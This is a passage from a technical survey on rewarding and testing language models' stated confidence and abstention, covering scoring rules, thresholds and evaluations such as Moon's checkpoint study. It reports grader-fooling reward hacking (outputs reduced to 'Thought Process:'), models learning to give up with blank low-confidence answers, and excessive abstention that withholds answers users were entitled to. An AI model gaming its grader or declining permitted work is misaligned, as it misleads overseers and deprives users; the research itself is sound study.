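A more serious problem arises when a model can produce outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. The best answer is then the one most likely to fool the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run, graded by a language model, in which 94% of the outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. If such a model also stated its confidence, the best report would be close to 100%. That would be an honest forecast of the grader's verdict, but it would give the user no information about the question.

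### Weak incentives near the honest report

The expected score is highest at the honest report, so it changes little near it. Under the Brier score, a report that is 0.1 away from the honest one lowers the expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01 points, and a report that is 0.05 away lowers it by 0.0025.

Random variation easily hides such small differences. Suppose a model's belief is 0.7 and training compares reports of 0.7 and 0.8. The 0.8 report scores 0.05 points higher if the answer is right and 0.15 points lower if it is wrong, so it does better 70% of the time even though it scores 0.01 points lower on average. It takes about 340 independent outcomes for that average difference to reach twice its standard error, and about 1,300 if the report is off by 0.05 instead of 0.1. Multiplying the score by ten doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor.

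The flatness also means that a model loses little by using only a few round numbers. If it states confidence in steps of 0.1, rounding lowers its expected score by at most 0.0025 points per question. This does little harm to the user, but a model used to saying "80%" or "90%" also gains little from learning finer distinctions. Wang and colleagues proved that numbers the model rarely samples also get little reinforcement.

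A penalty for moving away from the original model can preserve such a habit even after unlimited training. In the standard idealized version, the best policy gives each report a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(expected reward / penalty weight). Suppose a model with a belief of 0.7 originally says "80%" in 99 of 100 responses and "70%" in the other. A penalty weight of 0.01 raises the share of "70%" responses only from 1% to 2.7%, while a weight of 0.001 raises it to 99.6%. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in their gene experiment.

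Other parts of the reward can also move the best report. If users or graders prefer a confident tone, and this preference adds 0.2 times the stated confidence to the reward, the best report under the Brier score is 0.1 above the belief. Hathidara deliberately added a term of this kind, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) for a confidence c, to keep the model from reporting only 0 or 1. With the full Brier score, this term moves the best report for a belief of 0.9 down to 0.79. Rewards with such added terms still lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in live training on simulated household tasks.

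Limiting probabilities to keep the logarithmic score finite has a similar but usually tiny effect. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 in this score. They point out that a model with a belief of 0.9995 then gets its best expected score by reporting 1.

A correct answer earns a full point under RLCR, so differences in correctness can obscure a difference of 0.01 in the confidence score. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates correctness from confidence by updating the confidence part of a response only on its own score. This also made the logarithmic score usable. When that score was part of a single combined reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and state very low confidence, as happens with other unsound confidence rewards.

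A proper score may contribute less when the reward has more terms. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier term with rewards for correctness, format, varied confidences and answering many questions at a given level of risk. Removing the Brier term made little difference and sometimes improved the results, although some of the other terms also reward useful confidences.

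## Checking whether a trained model does what the rule asks

Training can miss the best report in many ways, so a developer has to test the finished model. Measuring how often the model declines is not enough to test abstention, because a model can decline often while ignoring the threshold or declining questions it would have answered correctly.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separately tests each thing that a threshold-following model must do. It uses 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The main subjects were 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the credit version of Chow's rule, which gives t points for abstaining. Moon did not train these checkpoints on the rule, so the tests show how well they follow it as an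 instruction.

### Declining as an available reply

Some models hardly ever reply "I don't know", whatever the threshold. A jump in abstentions when the prompt merely names the reply is one sign of this. At t = 0.75, Moon's checkpoints abstained on 20% of the questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention, so naming the abstention probably matters more than restricting the format.

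Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when true/false questions include an "Unknown" option, models often choose it, even on questions they answer correctly without it.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The test stated no threshold, but it shows that a model can abstain often, mostly regardless of whether a correct option is available.

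### The answer rate at different thresholds

As t rises, a model that follows the rule should answer the same number of questions or fewer. The table shows the average abstention rate of Moon's 12 checkpoints on 500 of the questions.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

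With the line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, which is clearly the wrong direction. At 93%, abstention had little room to rise, but that does not fully explain the result, because abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models where it stayed between 38% and 66% with the line.

A model can follow the rule and still have a flat answer rate. If it gives nearly all its answers a probability below 0.5, it should decline nearly everything at all these thresholds. The developer therefore also needs to know how often the model is right when it must answer. In Moon's test, a calibrated filter on the checkpoints' own answers could have let through 46% of them at t = 0.5, and 71% of those were right. The checkpoints' beliefs would have to be far too pessimistic to justify declining 93%.

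A high answer rate can also be what the rule asks for. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model was trained on grade-school mathematics with a penalty that made answering the better choice only when the chance of being right was above about 0.75. The model's answers were right 70% of the time before training, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps. Answering had then become the better choice, and the model went on answering 94% of the problems.

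### Reversals on single questions

An average can hide inconsistent decisions. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.9. No fixed belief would make both decisions follow the rule, because declining requires the model to give its answer a probability of at most 0.5, and answering requires at least 0.9.

Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the "I abstain" line, they affected between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, and averaged 13.5%. The final version of OLMo 3 7B had the most. With the line, the share was at most 7.6%, though a model that declines almost everything has few chances to reverse itself. Moon can't rule out that the stated threshold changes the model's belief about its answer, in which case a reversal would not break the rule.

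### Comparing a supplied probability with the threshold

A developer can remove the model's own uncertainty from the test by supplying the probability. On 50 questions, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint responded to the threshold more than most, but it behaved as if stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 were about 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68.

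The three Tulu 3 checkpoints did much better when the prompt left out the question and the answer, scoring 0.30 to 0.51 instead of 0.03 to 0.05. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar contrast in older models. When a wrong answer lost a point and a correct one earned nothing, the models refused only 6–42% of hard science questions, although refusing was always best. In a gamble with the same payoffs but no question, they refused 93–99% of the time.

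Neither result of the probe is conclusive. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so they may have failed partly because the two differed. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models Moon tested, scored 0.46, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstentions on ordinary questions by only 3.4 percentage points.

### Whether the model declines the right questions

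A model that passes these checks can still do worse than one that always abstains. On the penalty scale, where abstaining earns 0, all 12 of Moon's checkpoints scored between −1.08 and −0.23 per question at t = 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues ran this test on four leading models from 2025, using all of SimpleQA. All four abstained more as t rose. Their scores, which Moon reprints on the penalty scale, were still below zero:

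| Model | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A negative score means that the share of correct answers among those given was below t. An error loses 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9, which exaggerates the difference between the columns. But the results also get worse on the credit scale, where Gemini 3 Pro scores about 0.01 points less than always abstaining at t = 0.75 and about 0.15 points less at t = 0.9.

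A developer can find out which answers a model withholds by asking for a best guess after each abstention. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this two-stage test on a method that changes only the prompt. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table compares this method with others for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column applies the prompt's payoffs to the published rates.

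| Method | Answer rate | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |
| Filter on stated confidence | 56% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

Zong and colleagues rate a method by the share of wrong answers it withholds minus the share of correct answers it withholds. I-CALM scores 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the plain "I don't know" instruction. Across three models, its average score was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest baseline with the same answer rate, though GPT-5 mini was an exception.

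Scoring by the announced payoffs gives a different ranking. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.7. With I-CALM, 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. The plain instruction did better on this measure but is unreliable, since it made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions.

A stricter instruction may make a model more reluctant to act without making it better at telling when it should. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), when Claude Opus 4.7 was strictly instructed to check each request before acting, its rate of correctly holding back rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but its success rate on tasks it should have carried out fell by 19.7 percentage points. A standard measure of how well it told the two kinds of task apart hardly changed, from 1.73 to 1.77.

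### Incentives, beliefs or application

These failures could come from bad incentives, from bad beliefs or from not applying the rule. The prompt-only tests provide little evidence about incentives under Chow's rule, because stating a score in a prompt doesn't reward the model. Earlier training on accuracy may explain a habit of guessing. A model's failure to follow a prompted rule is not evidence that training on that rule would fail. After training a model on the rule, a developer can compare the average reward for its decisions with the average reward for a simple alternative, such as always abstaining. If the alternative earns more, the reward favored better behavior, but training didn't produce it.

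A program can apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence, which separates the model's beliefs from how it applies the rule to them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stating penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are adjusted for penalty size, and always abstaining scores 0.

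| Model | Own decisions | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The improvement measures how much the model lost by not applying the rule to the confidence it stated. The remaining shortfall comes from overconfidence. Most of GPT-5 mini's loss came from not applying the rule, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more through overconfidence. This assumes that stated confidence matches the model's belief, which the test can't confirm.

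Other experiments suggest that models have trouble applying the rule. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to resemble its activity on questions where it was more or less confident. Higher confidence led to fewer abstentions and lower confidence to more, so the model does use its confidence when deciding whether to answer. But models may not use the stated threshold. GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of four-option questions at a threshold of 10%. Under the rule, it should have answered all of them, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

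Wu, Tam and colleagues got better decisions by asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate prompts. With a penalty of 8 on hard science questions, GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. The average for six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, so overconfidence remained a serious problem for most of them. The frontier models responded to t, but we can't use their scores to separate overconfident beliefs from too weak a response, because both would produce negative scores.

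### An outside threshold and training on thresholds

Moon also tested a program that decides whether to show an answer. Like Terven and colleagues' calibrated filter, it uses each checkpoint's judgment of its own answers, adjusted on labeled questions. The design guarantees that the answer rate never rises as t increases. The program showed 46%, 17% and 4% of answers at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line gave an answer rate of 7–9% at every threshold.

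At t = 0.5, the program scored 0.067 points per question more than that prompt on the credit scale. The difference was uncertain at t = 0.75 and only 0.006 points at t = 0.9. These results used labels from the same mix of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program showed 29% of answers at t = 0.75 and scored lower than always abstaining would have.

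Moon then trained two versions of OLMo 3 7B to imitate this program's decisions, one at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and the other at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the answer rates.

| Decisions by | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Model trained at four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
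| Outside program | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The two-threshold model answered more questions at 0.5 than at the more lenient 0.3. The four-threshold model correctly answered more questions at more lenient thresholds and made reversals on only 0.1% of questions. It beat always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not trained on, but not at 0.75. It also failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run, because at all four untrained thresholds its decisions matched the program's decisions for a neighboring trained threshold at least as well as those for the untrained threshold itself. The result comes from a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only cause of the improvement.

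Both models' behavior depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, they answered about 93% of the questions at t = 0.75. A developer should therefore repeat the checks with rephrased prompts. Not every model failed, since Qwen2.5-7B, trained at two thresholds, scored better at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. All these models learned by imitation, whereas He and colleagues trained theirs with Chow's reward, so these results don't show how well that reward works.

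### Testing stated confidence

Calibration error is the usual test of stated confidence, but a model can pass it even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model always answers 50 questions correctly and another 50 incorrectly. The table compares three ways the model could report its confidence. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong | Calibration error | Brier penalty | Ranking score |
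|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.485 | 0.48 | 1 |

Calibration error misses the uninformative reports in the second row, and the ranking score misses the overconfidence in the third. The Brier penalty detects both problems but doesn't distinguish them, so a developer needs all three measures.

Calibration error is even worse as a reward, because it can favor an uninformative report. Suppose there are ten groups of ten questions, and the model's chance of being right is 5% in the first group, 15% in the next, and so on up to 95%. If it reports these chances honestly, luck alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.10, because each group is so small. If it reports 50% for all 100 questions, the average error is only about 0.03. Training the model to reduce this error would push it to stop distinguishing the groups in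 its reports.

A proper score can also improve while the model's confidence becomes nearly useless. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to state the recalibrated probability that its answer was right. In two of three runs, the trained model reported 29% for about 99% of its answers. The average Brier penalty still fell by 0.30, because the original model had reported near certainty for almost every answer. But the ranking score was 0.29 lower than that of the probabilities the model was trained to state.

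Comparing models on the Brier penalty is also risky, because each model's penalty depends on its own answers. In the tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 nano had a lower penalty than Gemini 3 Flash (0.332 against 0.485), even though it was right far less often. Its average confidence was 51%, compared with 89% for Gemini.

### Short checks for intervals and confidence rewards

- **Coverage and interval score.** Count how often 90% intervals contain the truth, and compute Winkler's score as well. A model can reach 90% coverage with absurdly wide intervals on nine questions and a wrong guess on the tenth, but its Winkler score will be poor.
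- **Requested level.** Ask for 50%, 80% and 95% intervals on the same questions. If coverage barely changes, as in FermiEval, the model is not using the percentage.
- **Direction of misses.** Count misses above and below the intervals separately. A large difference shows a bias that total coverage hides.
- **Accuracy.** Compare the model with one trained on the same questions for correctness alone, separately for easy and hard questions. A loss concentrated on hard ones suggests that the confidence reward favors wrong answers. The developer should choose the acceptable loss beforehand. Moon allowed 2 percentage points, and the confidence-trained model failed because its estimated loss of 1.2 points could have been as large as 2.7.
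- **Answers with very low confidence.** Read a sample. Blank or trivial answers with a confidence near 0 are a sign that the model has learned to give up on purpose.
- **Counting abstentions.** Check by hand how the grader treats replies that neither answer nor clearly decline. For one reasoning model in Moon's study, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.
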